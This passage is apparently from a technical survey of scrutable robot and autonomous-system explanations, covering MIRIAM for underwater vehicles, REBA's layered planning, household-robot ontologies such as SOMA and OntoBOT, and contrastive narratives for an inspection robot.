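The prototype's explanations could also be unfaithful to its decisions. The dialogue works like a debate in which one side defends an argument and the other raises objections. The defender should be able to win exactly when grounded semantics accepts the argument. Oren and colleagues describe a debate format with this property, but the prototype used an older one that they call unsound. In principle, then, the dialogue could defend a conclusion that the program's own calculation did not support, so using the same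 rules for both does not guarantee that they agree. The group knew how to fix the flaw.

In its project description, the University of Aberdeen promised "extensive experiments" on how to present plans and the reasons for them, but the group's experiments tested only parts of the approach. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014), in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, tested whether people draw the same conclusions from arguments as the formal theory does. They gave each of 161 people one of eight short texts in which two speakers disagreed. Four of the texts included a reason to trust one speaker more. The other four added a reason to doubt that speaker, and the researchers expected readers of these to say they could not tell who was right.

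The most common answer matched the prediction in seven of the eight texts. The exception was a text about a romantic relationship, where only 16% of readers said they could not tell. Readers also used their own knowledge. In the simpler text about a weather forecast, 45% refused to take a side, and one explained that "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate." A drone operator will probably also use their own knowledge to judge a report of low visibility. That's useful if the operator can add the missing knowledge to the system, but it also means that a formally correct argument may not convince them.

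The researchers wrote those texts by hand, so the experiment did not test the program's own explanations. Tintarev and Masthoff ran four experiments on how to display a plan in *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Plan Presentational Choices* (2016). Highlighting steps could help people perform better, but they found this only after accounting for differences in people's working memory. Neither study had operators question a drone. In 2020, four years after the project ended, Oren and colleagues still listed a full evaluation with users as future work.

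### How MIRIAM explains an underwater vehicle

An operator can't watch an underwater vehicle at work, and its messages arrive slowly and unreliably. MIRIAM runs alongside SeeTrack, SeeByte's commercial display, which shows the vehicle's predicted path on a map. Operators can type questions to MIRIAM in ordinary English, which was a clear advance on typing "alpA". They can ask for one vehicle's battery level, for example, and then ask "What about vehicle1?" without repeating the rest of the question.

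In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) asked an expert to watch videos of missions and say aloud why the vehicle was behaving as it was. They turned this commentary into a decision tree for producing explanations. The tree starts with a behaviour, such as rising to the surface, and branches into the possible reasons for it, which become more specific further down.

When an operator asks "why?", MIRIAM compares the tree with the mission's current status and history, picks out the reasons that fit and calculates a confidence for each. It labels a confidence above 80% as high, between 40% and 80% as medium and below 40% as low. It then puts the reasons into fixed sentence templates, because customers in the military and the energy industry wanted standard wording.

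In one example, the operator sees a vehicle spiralling up and asks why. MIRIAM gives two possible reasons, both with medium confidence. The vehicle may be surfacing to fix its position by GPS, because the signals do not travel through water, or moving to a safe depth of five metres. A little later, a message shows that the vehicle has reached the start of its survey. The operator asks again, and MIRIAM now gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence, because the new information fits that branch of the tree much better than the other.

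MIRIAM also answers "why not" questions. If the display shows that a vehicle has not fixed its position for some time, the operator can ask why, and MIRIAM gives the constraints that the expert described. However, some users told the researchers informally that confidence labels such as "likely" might make them less confident in the system as a whole, which could be a problem in high-risk work.

### How many reasons, and how much detail

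In *Explainable Autonomy* (2018), Chiyah Garcia and colleagues then tested how much an explanation should include. They used two terms from research on song recommenders. Completeness is how many of the possible reasons an explanation gives, and soundness is how much detail it gives about each. In the GPS example, a complete answer gives both possible reasons, and a sound one adds that the vehicle needs the fix at the start of the survey to improve the quality of its data.

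The study's 21 participants all worked with software for underwater vehicles. The researchers divided them into three groups of seven, and each group saw one style of explanation. Everyone watched videos of the same three missions, in which an operator asked why a vehicle was spiralling or why it was not going to a target. After each video, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 7. At the end, they answered a questionnaire about trust.

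| Average score | Several terse reasons | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding overall | 5.86 | 5.31 | 5.00 |
| Understanding what the vehicle was doing | 6.14 | 5.57 | 5.19 |
| Understanding how such vehicles work | 5.57 | 5.05 | 4.81 |
| Worth reading | 6.24 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Satisfaction | 6.06 | 5.56 | 5.51 |
| Trust | 72.0% | 76.7% | 68.4% |

Explanations that gave several terse reasons scored significantly higher than either alternative on all three measures of understanding. Differences in trust, satisfaction and whether the explanations were worth reading were not significant. The researchers suggest that experts already knew the details and found them distracting. In the earlier study of song recommenders, whose users needed no special knowledge, explanations with both more reasons and more detail did better.

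In one video, the most likely reason changed between the operator's first and second questions. People who had seen all the possible reasons could easily accept the change, but to the group that got one reason at a time, MIRIAM seemed to have switched to a completely different explanation. By the third video, however, this group gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work, so a single reason may be enough when people have time to learn.

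These scores measure how much participants thought the explanations increased their understanding. The study didn't test whether they could correctly say what the vehicle was doing or predict what it would do next. Before the study, participants had rated their knowledge of underwater vehicles at more than 6 out of 7. Each average in the understanding rows combines three ratings from each of seven people, and ratings from the same person are likely to be similar. The statistical tests seem to have treated all 21 ratings as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it was.

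The study's most important limitation for scrutability is that all three groups saw explanations from the same tree. It could therefore show which version of the expert's account people preferred, but not whether they would notice if that account was wrong.

### What the answers depend on

Suppose SeeByte updates an underwater vehicle so that it surfaces whenever it detects a leak, but nobody updates MIRIAM's tree. The vehicle detects a leak just as it reaches the start of a survey. The operator asks why it is spiralling up, and MIRIAM answers, with high confidence, that it is fixing its position. All the data fit that reason, and the real one is not in the tree. MIRIAM's confidence measures only how well a reason fits the mission compared with the other reasons in the expert's tree, so it can be high even when the tree doesn't match the controller.

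More detail wouldn't help, because it would come from the same tree. An explanation that counts as highly sound in the MIRIAM study can therefore still be unfaithful. If the operator noticed the mistake and someone added leaks to the tree, MIRIAM would give better answers, but the vehicle would behave as before.

The Aberdeen program can also be wrong about the world. It may omit a landing system that exists or use an outdated figure for a vehicle's weight. Finding such a mistake in the explanation is useful because the same mistake led to the decision. When the driver deletes the accident, the recommended route changes.

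This advantage depends on someone writing the vehicle's choices as rules before the program can explain them. Many vehicles already have another kind of controller, which an operator's employer may not be able to replace or even inspect. MIRIAM needs only mission data and an expert who knows how the vehicle behaves. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues point out that the method would work even if the controller were a neural network. Their expert came from the same group as the operators, so the explanations used ideas that operators already had.

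The Aberdeen approach gives faithful answers if the program that explains a decision has the same facts as the program that made it. An underwater vehicle's connection can be slow and unreliable, so a computer on shore might have the right rules but lack the latest sensor reading, and its explanation would then also be a guess. MIRIAM at least shows operators when the data leave several possibilities open. For the explanation to be faithful, the vehicle would have to record the facts it used and send them with its decision.

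### Later tests and newer systems

Researchers have tested MIRIAM more than SAsSy, though mostly as a way to keep track of a mission. Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Keep Me in the Loop*, found that experienced operators on simulated missions understood the situation better when they had the chat interface as well as the map. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications for Improved Command and Control of AUVs* (2018) reports sea trials of the system in which a surface vehicle relayed messages between the underwater vehicles and the control centre, using sound below the water and radio above it. Neither result shows whether MIRIAM's reasons matched the controller's.

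*Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* (Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from Heriot-Watt and SeeByte, describes a program that reads an underwater vehicle's actual plan, along with messages about each action as the vehicle carries it out. The program turns a line of planning code into a sentence saying that the vehicle has started moving from one point to another, when it started and how long the move should take. If an action fails, the program reports the kind of fault, how serious it is and what the vehicle will do instead.

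This program would report a leak only if the vehicle's own fault detection had reported one, which makes its account of events more reliable than an expert's guess. It describes what the vehicle is doing and what went wrong, but not why the planner chose one plan over another. It also only passes information to the operator, so the operator cannot use it to dispute a fact. Gavriilidis and colleagues demonstrated it on an inspection mission but did not test it with operators.

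Other researchers have continued to build explanations from the program that makes the decisions. Dennis and Oren (2022) propose a dialogue between a person and a belief-desire-intention agent, a program that chooses actions using explicit beliefs and goals. The dialogue is for cases where the person's understanding of the program's instructions or surroundings may differ from the information in the program.

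Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, explains the actions of the same kind of agent. In the main example, an agent that wants coffee can go to the kitchen with a staff card, use a colleague's machine or pay at a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched its own card has six parts: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, the colleague was out, it ranked its own card above a borrowed one, and it ranked kitchen coffee above shop coffee.

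If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card and not a colleague's, only two of these items matter: it had its own card, and it preferred using that to borrowing one. Winikoff's method finds them by locating the point where the two options diverge in the agent's tree of goals and plans, and leaving out whatever they share. The method also assumes that the person accepts everything the agent did earlier. Unlike answers in the Aberdeen dialogue, this one includes the agent's preferences, so a person can see when a preference determined the choice.

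Winikoff also tested explanations with people and found some evidence that they preferred the shorter, contrastive answers, and that these answers increased their trust and sense of understanding. But giving an explanation at all had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. Winikoff's agent, like the Aberdeen program, takes its answers from the structure that produced the action, so an explanation can be faithful to that structure without being useful to the person who asked for it.

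## Describing a robot's actions at several levels of detail

A full explanation of why Winikoff's coffee agent fetched a staff card took six items, and a household robot makes many more choices than that when it brings someone a drink. A person who asks what the robot is doing usually wants a short answer, but if the cup slips, the same person may need to look at one movement of the gripper. *Scrutable Robot Actions Using a Hierarchical Ontological Model* (Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, 2022) proposes an ontology-based system that models a robot's knowledge at different levels of detail. The system is meant to let people unfold the robot's sequences of actions, which should make them easier to scrutinise.

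### Unfolding the cup errand

An invented breakdown of the household robot's errand illustrates the idea:

```
bring a drink
    fetch the cup
        reach for it
        grasp it
        lift it
    fill the cup
    deliver the cup
```

Filling and delivering would break down into smaller steps in the same way. If someone asks why the robot is doing a particular step, the answer is the larger step it belongs to; for example, the robot is reaching for the cup in order to fetch it. If they ask how the robot does a step, the answer is the smaller steps listed under it.

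| Level | Question it answers | Fault that belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Bring a drink | What is the robot trying to achieve? | It misheard the request |
| Fetch, fill, deliver | Why has it gone to the shelf, and what comes next? | The cup's stored location is wrong, or fetching has no precondition about cleanliness |
| Reach, grasp, lift | What did the arm do just before it stopped? | The fingers closed beside the handle |

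People may notice a fault at a different level from the one where they can correct it. When the shelf is empty, the arm stops while reaching, and someone who looked only at the lowest level might suspect the camera or the motors. The fault is one level up, where "cup on shelf" is a precondition of fetching but is false. When a cup slips, the middle level shows only that fetching failed, and the cause is at a lower level. People therefore need to be able to move between levels in both directions, and the descriptions at adjacent levels have to agree.

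### How REBA connects rooms to grid cells

In *REBA*, Sridharan, Zhang and colleagues (2015) worked out this agreement mathematically for robots that find and move objects in an office building. Their architecture describes the building with two transition diagrams, which show the possible states of the world and the actions that lead from one state to another. In the coarse diagram, a state specifies which room the robot is in and which room each object is in. The fine diagram divides each room into grid cells, and a state specifies the cells that the robot and objects are in.

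The same action can have different preconditions in the two diagrams. To grasp a cup, the robot must be in the same room as the cup according to the coarse diagram, and in the same cell according to the fine one. The coarse diagram is enough for planning a route through the building, but the robot needs the fine one once it is in the kitchen and the cup is on the far side.

Rules that Sridharan and colleagues call bridge axioms connect the two descriptions. One of them gives a thing's room from its cell:

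```
loc(Thing) = Room   if   component(Cell, Room)  and  loc*(Thing) = Cell
```

The star marks the fine version of a term. If the robot is in cell 5 and cell 5 is part of the kitchen, the robot is in the kitchen. Objects can have parts too. In one extended example, a cup consists of a handle and a base, and the robot can grasp only these parts. Under a bridge axiom, a robot holding a part of the cup is also holding the cup.

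The fine diagram counts as a refinement of the coarse one if it meets these conditions:

1. Every fine state, with the extra detail removed, is a possible coarse state.
2. Every coarse state has at least one fine state that matches it.
3. For every coarse action, a path of actions that the robot can execute directly leads from any fine version of the starting state to a fine version of the end state. Every state along the path matches either the start or the end of the coarse action.

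A stronger form of refinement also requires that the robot can test, while it acts, whether the intended change has happened.

The third condition matters most for scrutability. If the coarse plan has the robot moving from the office to the kitchen, every fine state on the path has to place the robot in a cell of one of those two rooms. "The robot moved from the office to the kitchen" is then a fair summary of the path and doesn't leave out a detour through the library. Sridharan and colleagues prove that the two descriptions of their example office meet the conditions, and they expect the same construction to work in many other settings. But the proof doesn't show that the descriptions match the building, and both will be wrong in the same way if someone has put up a partition that neither includes.

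### Zooming in on one action

The fine diagram of a whole floor is far too large for the robot to reason about at once. When the robot starts a coarse action, REBA cuts the fine diagram down to the part that the action involves, a step that Sridharan and colleagues call zooming. It keeps any object that the action names, any object in a fact that the action changes, and any object in a fact that could make the action impossible. For grasping a cup in the kitchen, it keeps the robot, the cup, the kitchen and the kitchen's cells, and leaves out the textbooks and the other rooms.

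Ignoring irrelevant facts can greatly reduce the number of combinations to consider. If *m* changeable facts can each take *k* values, there are *k*<sup>*m*</sup> combinations. With 100 facts that are each true or false, that is 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. If only two of those facts are relevant, there are only four.

Zooming should help people as well as the processor, because it automatically lists the few things that could matter to the step that went wrong. Sridharan and colleagues argue that this makes errors easier to understand and fix. But the list is only as reliable as the preconditions. If nobody has written that a locked door prevents movement, the door will not be on the list when the robot gets stuck behind it.

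Within the zoomed part, the robot works with probabilities, because its wheels and camera are unreliable. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model that assigns a probability to each possible state and updates it after every action and observation:

new belief(s′) ∝ P(observation | s′, action) × Σ P(s′ | s, action) × old belief(s)

The sum runs over every state *s* that the robot might have been in before. Suppose a textbook is equally likely to be in any of a room's four cells, and the camera is right 95% of the time about whether the book is in the cell it checks. Before the robot checks a cell, the probability that the book is there is 25%. One sighting raises it to 0.95 × 0.25 ÷ (0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75), or about 86%, and a second independent sighting raises it to about 99%.

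Once a statement's probability is high enough (Sridharan and colleagues mention thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9), the robot adds the statement to its coarse history as a plain fact. A person reading the history sees "the textbook is in the main library" without its probability.

If the robot checks every cell and finds nothing, the program has to explain the failure at the coarse level. Its designers gave it ranked defaults: textbooks are usually in the main library, then the auxiliary library, then the office. The failed search contradicts the first default, so the program drops that default for this book, concludes that the book was never in the main library and plans a trip to the auxiliary library. These defaults resemble those in the Aberdeen drone's rules, and anyone who knows that the textbooks have moved could correct them by editing a line or two.

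### Testing REBA in simulation and on robots

Sridharan and colleagues compared REBA with a system that used only a POMDP for the fine description. In simulations with 1,000 trials for each point on their graphs, REBA succeeded more often and needed fewer actions, and its advantage grew with the number of cells. In other simulations, with 10,000 trials per point, the version with defaults found and moved objects in fewer actions than a version without them.

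Sridharan and colleagues also tried replacing each default with a probability, such as a 90% chance that a textbook is in the library. Higher probabilities helped when every object was in its default place, but when none was, they made the robot take more actions and fail more often. Accurate probabilities brought performance close to REBA's, but the researchers point out that these take a lot of effort to obtain and may go out of date. An ordered list of usual places is also much easier for a person to check than a set of probabilities.

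The trials on real robots were smaller. A wheeled robot completed 50 trials on two floors of a computer science building, where the third floor alone had 15 rooms. In 15 pairs of trials with the same starting positions and target objects, the POMDP system took 1.64 times as long as REBA on average. A second robot completed 40 trials in three rooms arranged for a robot butler, where the POMDP system took 2.3 times as long as REBA. In later work on a related architecture, Sridharan, Gomez and Riley reported that it was more reliable and efficient with zooming than without it.

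These results are good evidence that two linked levels help a robot to plan, but weaker evidence that they help people. Sridharan and colleagues supported their claim that the design increases confidence in the robot's behaviour by walking through example runs, and did not test whether anyone outside the team could find a fault. The physical robots also did not pick anything up. One had no arm, and the other extended its gripper and asked someone to put the object in it. "Fetch" was therefore broken down into "reach, grasp, lift" only on paper and in simulation.

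### Changing a cut by changing a fact

In REBA, a corrected fact mostly changes where the robot goes. *Towards a Knowledge Engineering Methodology for Flexible Robot Manipulation in Everyday Tasks* (Kümpel, Töberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that uses an ontology to determine how it moves. The robot has one general plan for cutting, made up of body movements such as approaching, lowering and lifting. The plan leaves open details such as where to cut and how many times, which the robot fills in by querying an ontology about food while it works.

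The ontology distinguishes kinds of cutting by details such as where the knife starts and what the action takes as input. Slicing starts at the end of the food, while halving starts in the middle and uses a single cut. Quartering takes a half as its input and produces quarters, so the food must be halved first. The ontology also records whether each part of a fruit is edible, should be removed or must be removed. For example, an orange must be peeled before it is eaten, but an apple's skin can stay on.

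Kümpel and colleagues asked a simulated robot to quarter an apple. Before it started, the robot queried the ontology for the right tool. Any cutting tool would do, so it took the knife it could see. From further queries, it learned that it had to remove the core, that halving came before quartering, and that the number of cuts was one. Before each cut, the robot looked up the position, the object to cut and the object that would result. It made eleven queries in all.

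If someone changes the position for halving from the middle to the end, only one movement changes. The next time the robot looks up the position, it should bring the knife down near the end of the apple and cut off a slice. If they instead reclassify apple skin as a part that must come off, the order of the steps changes, because the robot should plan to peel the apple first, provided it has a way to peel. Kümpel and colleagues tested a new task rather than an edited fact, but an edit would affect the knife's movement through the same queries.

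Kümpel and colleagues make clear that this only works for details that the plan has a variable for. If someone adds a fact about how hard to press on a pumpkin, and the cutting plan has no variable for pressure, the ontology will contain a sensible, readable fact that has no effect on the robot. A person who wants to correct the robot therefore needs to know which facts it looks up, and a log of the eleven queries would show them.

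Some details are also hard to write down in advance. "Any cutting tool" is specific enough for an apple, but *A Perception-Manipulation Robotics System for Food Cutting* (2026) reports that a fruit knife struggled or failed on potatoes, sweet potatoes and bread, which a serrated knife cut more easily. That system makes a trial cut with the fruit knife and measures the forces to decide whether to switch. Its developers used data from 14 foods to design the trial cut. A trial cut measures the loaf on the board, whereas a general fact about bread may be wrong for a very fresh loaf. The robot could combine written facts with trial cuts by storing each result, such as "this loaf needs the serrated knife", where a person could read and dispute it.

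### What SOMA and OntoBOT add

Kümpel and colleagues took much of their vocabulary for actions from the Socio-physical Model of Activities (SOMA), an ontology developed by Everyday Activity Science and Engineering (EASE), a research centre at the University of Bremen. EASE describes SOMA as a shared framework for describing how activities are composed, how objects take part in them and how the surroundings allow or limit them.

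*Foundations of the Socio-physical Model of Activities (SOMA) for Autonomous Robotic Agents* (Beßler, Porzel and colleagues, 2020) starts from the problem that a spoken request leaves out most of what a robot needs to carry it out. SOMA represents both the physical and the social context of an activity. A physical description might record that a jug tilted and water left it. Whether that was pouring a drink or spilling one depends on the task and on where the water was supposed to go. Separating the movement from its interpretation is useful for corrections, because a robot can record a movement accurately and still misinterpret it, and then only the interpretation needs to change.

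A common vocabulary can also keep the parts of a robot consistent. *Deep understanding of everyday activity commands for household robots* describes a system that turns everyday language into executable plans and uses SOMA as the interface between its components. *Coherence Across Components in Cognitive Systems* applies a similar idea to a fitness trainer, where one ontology supplies both part of the plan's hierarchy and the explanations that users see. If both come from the same statements, the explanations are less likely to diverge from the plan than in MIRIAM, where the tree was written separately.

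OntoBOT, the service-robot vocabulary, builds on SOMA and other ontologies, adding only three classes and seven relations. *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* criticises SOMA's treatment of affordances, the actions that an object makes possible. According to the paper, a drawer in SOMA is simply openable. In OntoBOT, it is openable only for a robot that has the capability to open drawers. To retrieve a spoon, a robot has to open the drawer and grasp the spoon. Each action requires an affordance, and each affordance requires a capability, so a query can find which step a robot can't do and which capability it lacks.

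OntoBOT's developers described two kitchen activities, preparing breakfast and tidying up afterwards, and four robots:

| Robot | Grasp, hold and place | Open drawers | Pour |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIAGo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HSR | Yes | Yes | No report found |
| UR3 | Yes | Not in its standard configuration | Yes |
| Stretch | Yes | No evidence found | No evidence found |

Breakfast includes orange juice and cereal with milk, which someone has to pour. If HSR's list of capabilities leaves out pouring, a person can find out that this omission makes the robot unsuitable for breakfast. They would also need to know that the developers left pouring out because they knew of no report of HSR doing it, rather than because it had failed a test. An owner who has seen HSR pour milk should be able to add the capability, much as the drone's operator could add the working landing system.

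The developers ran their questions as database queries on 421 statements about the activities and 50 about the robots. This tests whether the ontology can represent the right distinctions, but not whether a robot would act on them, so there is clearer evidence that OntoBOT is readable than that it can drive a robot's behaviour.

### The cost of writing an ontology

A designer has to write these descriptions, and each level adds work. For REBA, the designer lists the rooms, objects, actions and preconditions, then the cells and parts, the bridge axioms, the conditions under which the robot can observe each thing, and the ways each action can go wrong. The robot then repeats its actions many times while a person or an accurate external sensor records what actually happens, so the designer can estimate the probabilities.

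Sridharan and colleagues reply that much of this happens only once. The hierarchy of kinds and the general rules rarely change in a given setting, while the list of particular objects changes more often. The definitions of refinement and the rules for observing things carry over to other robots and buildings, and zooming needs no further input. A resident could sensibly update the list of cups, then, while an engineer maintains the bridge axioms. But many household faults concern the general rules, as with the missing precondition about clean cups, and a resident would have to wait for the engineer to correct those.

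Kümpel and colleagues built their food ontology by hand. The verbs were manageable because, in a large collection of how-to articles, six groups covering 13 verbs accounted for 99.72% of the sentences that used a more specific word for cutting. Food was harder, and when they tried to automate part of the process, they began with 257 fruits and 31 vegetables from an existing ontology and were left with 18 fruits and one vegetable after dropping those that appeared in fewer than 1% of the steps in either of two collections of instructions. They still sorted the verbs into groups by hand, which they describe as hard to automate.

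One proposal is to use language models to extract more of the knowledge, and an older experiment shows both the appeal and the risk. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), GPT-4 drafted an action for slicing food. Its preconditions reasonably required a knife, a cutting board and something sliceable, but they also required the food to be directly on the furniture instead of on the board. A planner that followed them could put a tomato and a cutting board side by side on the worktop and then slice the tomato next to the board.

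Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but it matters more for scrutability that a person with no training in robotics could find this one by reading a few lines before the robot moved a knife. Checking a draft takes much less work than writing one, though someone still has to check every action, and omissions are harder to spot than a tomato in the wrong place.

To suit different readers, *Knowledge Representation for Explainability* generates explanations at three levels of abstraction for a robot working alongside people. The lowest level lists the raw statements, for ontology experts and debugging. The middle level combines statements, and the highest adds plain-language definitions of the terms. This makes existing knowledge easier to read but can't fill gaps in it.

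### When the lowest level is a learned skill

An action can be broken down into smaller steps only up to a point. If the robot grasps with a neural network, "grasp" may be the most detailed step that anyone can read, because the level below it contains only the network's weights.

REBA can still work with such a skill, because it requires only a list of possible outcomes and how often each occurs. In an example from Sridharan and colleagues, a robot tries ten times to move to a neighbouring cell. It succeeds eight times, stays put once and ends up in the wrong cell once, so the designer enters probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A designer could count successful and failed grasps in the same way. An operator would then know roughly how far to rely on the robot's grasp, but not why a particular grasp failed or what to change.

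The figures also depend on the objects used to collect them, so a success rate measured on mugs may be badly wrong for wine glasses. REBA's designers can update the figures over time, but Sridharan and colleagues say the method is still limited in settings whose behaviour changes, and they want to remove that limitation. They found two levels sufficient for many robot tasks and left further levels as an open problem, so the three-level errand would need an extension of their method.

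### Faults that the upper level hides

A coarse account of a robot's actions is useful because it omits detail, but that detail can include a fault. In REBA, this can happen when the robot records a probable outcome as certain. Moving a cup from the kitchen to the office takes four coarse actions: move, grasp, move and put down. If the robot records each outcome as certain when it is 90% sure, given that the earlier ones were right, the chance that at least one entry is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The history lists four completed actions whether or not an entry is wrong. Sridharan and colleagues give the general formula for this risk, so a designer can at least calculate it and raise the confidence threshold to reduce it. Storing each probability beside the recorded outcome would let an operator see which entry to doubt first.

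The bridge axioms can also hide faults. Suppose the robot lifts the cup by its handle and the handle snaps off. The model permanently treats the handle as part of the cup, and a robot holding part of the cup counts as holding the cup. When the robot drives to the office with the handle, the coarse history places the cup in the office, although most of it is on the kitchen floor. The robot would discover the contradiction if it tested where the base was, but its plan doesn't call for that test.

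Sensors can produce the same effect. In *Leveraging Multimodal Haptic Sensory Data for Robust Cutting* (2019), a robot's knife hit the stone of a peach, and the software classified this as scraping the cutting board because the forces were high and the sound was similar. A robot that treated reaching the board as the end of a cut would wrongly record the peach as halved. Kümpel and colleagues have not yet extended their method to fruit with stones.

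Part of the remedy is to represent how to check an action as well as how to perform it. Costinescu, Figueredo and Burschka (2024) criticise KnowRob, the knowledge system that SOMA extends, for representing how to execute tasks but not how to verify that a skill is active. *Modeling Knowledge with the Concept Hierarchy for Household Action Recognition* (2025) describes their framework, which defines tasks, actions, skills and affordances, and supports recognising actions as well as planning them. REBA's stronger form of refinement has a similar purpose, since it requires that the robot can observe the result of each coarse action, although any check covers only what someone thought to test.

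In one REBA trial, a person asked the robot butler for a bag of crisps. The robot drove to the kitchen, found the crisps and asked someone there to place the bag on it, because it had no arm. When it returned, the person who had asked for crisps told it that it had brought chocolates. The robot then had to explain an observation that contradicted its history. It concluded that the person in the kitchen had given it the wrong bag, and it went back and fetched the crisps. Its plan had gone as expected on the way back from the kitchen, and it learned of the error only because someone looked at the bag and had a way to tell it.

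## An inspection robot that explains how one run differed from others

A person had to notice the robot butler's mistake, but a robot that does the same job many times can also detect an unusual run by comparing it with the others. Its operator may then want to know what was different. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures each run, stores the results in an ontology-based memory and retrieves the facts on which two runs differ. A language model then shortens and simplifies the result. Every step before the language model uses explicit facts and rules that a person could check.

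### Inspecting twelve metal cases

In a laboratory copy of an industrial task, a person and a robot arm check a tray of 12 metal cases for computer solid-state drives (SSDs) for surface damage. A camera on the arm photographs a case, and an image classifier labels it good or defective. If the classifier's confidence is above a set threshold, the robot accepts the label. Otherwise it leaves the case for the person, and a screen shows which cases need a second look.

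*An investigation of defect inspection performance through human-robot collaboration* (Sanjaya, Ahsan and colleagues, 2025) describes how infrared sensors under the tray register the person's decision by detecting whether they put the case back, if it is good, or leave it out, if it is defective. The robot inspected more than 1,600 cases an hour on its own when confidence was high, and more than 900 with the person's help when confidence was low.

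For the work on explanations, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues recorded 18 runs, all with the same person. They varied the confidence threshold and the order of the person's actions so that the runs would differ, and calculated three measures for each run. Their example compares two runs, called X and Y here:

| Measure | What it counts | Run X | Run Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Inspections by the robot and the person | 12 | 18 |
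| Duration | Time to finish the tray | 28.20 | 40.35 |
| Cost | Times the robot was not confident enough | 0 | 3 |

The example gives no unit for the durations, but seconds would fit the earlier figures, since 12 cases in 28 seconds is about 1,500 an hour. The robot's three doubts account for only three of the six extra inspections in run Y, because each doubted case needs one more inspection. The measures don't show what the other three were for.

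Lower is better on all three measures, but none of them counts damaged cases that the robot passed as good, so a run that missed more damage could still score better on all three. For example, if someone lowers the confidence threshold, the robot asks for help less often, which reduces the cost and the number of inspections and probably shortens the run. The threshold isn't one of the measures either, so an explanation based on them can show the operator that the robot had more doubts in run Y, but not that someone had raised the threshold beforehand. Designers can add other measures, such as how the person and the robot shared the work, but someone would have to inspect the cases again to count missed defects.

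### KnowRob and robots' memories of their work

The system's memory derives from KnowRob, which researchers at the University of Bremen developed for storing and querying what a robot knows. The doctoral thesis *Foundations of ontology-based explainable robots* (Olivares Alarcos, 2024) describes how KnowRob stores an activity as an episode, much like a video recording with a detailed log. One part of the episode holds sensor data, such as images, forces and the positions of objects. The other uses the terms of an ontology to describe the tasks, their goals and their observed effects.

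People and programs can query the log in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Adapted to the inspection task, a query about run Y might look like this:

```
triple('run Y', hasQuality, Q),  triple(Q, hasDataValue, V)
```

Q and V are blanks for the program to fill. It looks up every quality stored for run Y and its value, and returns a cost of 3, 18 tasks and a duration of 40.35.

Each fact can also include the period when it was true, which would help an accident investigator as long as corrections don't overwrite old entries. A fact that nobody has stored counts as unknown, not false. If the memory has no entry on whether a person took part in an activity, a query can't conclude that they didn't unless someone has stored that negative fact.

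In his thesis, Olivares Alarcos used this kind of memory to generate "explanatory narratives", a method first published in *Robot explanatory narratives of collaborative and adaptive experiences* (2023). A person and a robot filled a tray with numbered, coloured tokens. They worked together in three of the twelve recorded events, their collaboration broke down in three, and the robot changed its plan in six, for example because the person had just filled the compartment it was heading for. In one event, the person walked away. According to the narrative, the event was not a collaboration, and the robot had taken part in it but the person had not.

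The researchers recorded videos of the events and then entered the facts by hand. The narratives therefore showed how well a program could select and word facts that people had already checked, but not whether a robot could establish those facts itself. The inspection system goes further because it gets its measures from data recorded during each run.

In a pilot study, 30 people, nearly all with a background in engineering, AI or robotics, watched the twelve events as if training to work with the robot, and read a narrative after each one. Ten people were assigned to each of three levels of detail. All three levels scored above 6.5 out of 10 for usefulness, and the middle level scored highest. However, 80% of those who read the most detailed narratives said these had helped prepare them, compared with 50% of those who read the least detailed. Even so, 70% of those given the most detail would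 have preferred a summary. Olivares Alarcos concluded that the texts were "not natural enough", which could make them harder to understand.

### When one run counts as better

The inspection system takes its comparison rules from *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's example, someone asks a robot for a drink without saying which one, and the robot finds two plans. Fetching tea from the microwave involves six tasks, has a plan cost of 27 and would take 27 seconds. Fetching a cola from the fridge, which is further away, involves eight tasks, has a plan cost of 59 and would take 59 seconds.

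The rules compare the plans on each measure, so the tea plan is cheaper, faster and shorter. A plan is better overall only if it is better on every measure:

```
A is better than B   if   cost(A) < cost(B)
                     and  duration(A) < duration(B)
                     and  tasks(A) < tasks(B)
```

If one plan had a lower cost but took longer, the rules would draw no overall conclusion. As written, they would also draw none if the plans tied on any measure. This caution seems right for the inspection task, where the system has no basis for deciding how much extra time to accept for less doubt. Designers can replace the rule with one that weights each measure, but an operator would then need to see the weights to question the result, just as the drone's operator would need to see how its designers had ranked the rules.

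The comparison rules are written in Prolog because the version of the standard ontology language that the robot uses can't express them. A rule must ensure that the costs it compares belong to the same two plans it ranks, and Olivares Alarcos explains that the language can't require this when a plan appears more than once in a rule. Someone who read only the ontology would find the relation "is better plan than", but not the test for when it holds.

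### Typical and atypical runs

The 2026 system also records whether each run was typical. For each measure, the typical range is the highest density interval, the narrowest interval that holds a chosen share of the past values. To find it, the program sorts the *n* past values, multiplies *n* by the share and rounds up to get *k*. It then keeps the group of *k* neighbouring values with the smallest difference between its lowest and highest value.

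Suppose that ten runs took 40, 41, 42, 43, 44, 45, 46, 60, 75 and 90 seconds, and that the share is 0.7. The range must hold seven runs, so there are four candidates:

| Range in seconds | Width |
|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | 6 |
| 41 to 60 | 19 |
| 42 to 75 | 33 |
| 43 to 90 | 47 |

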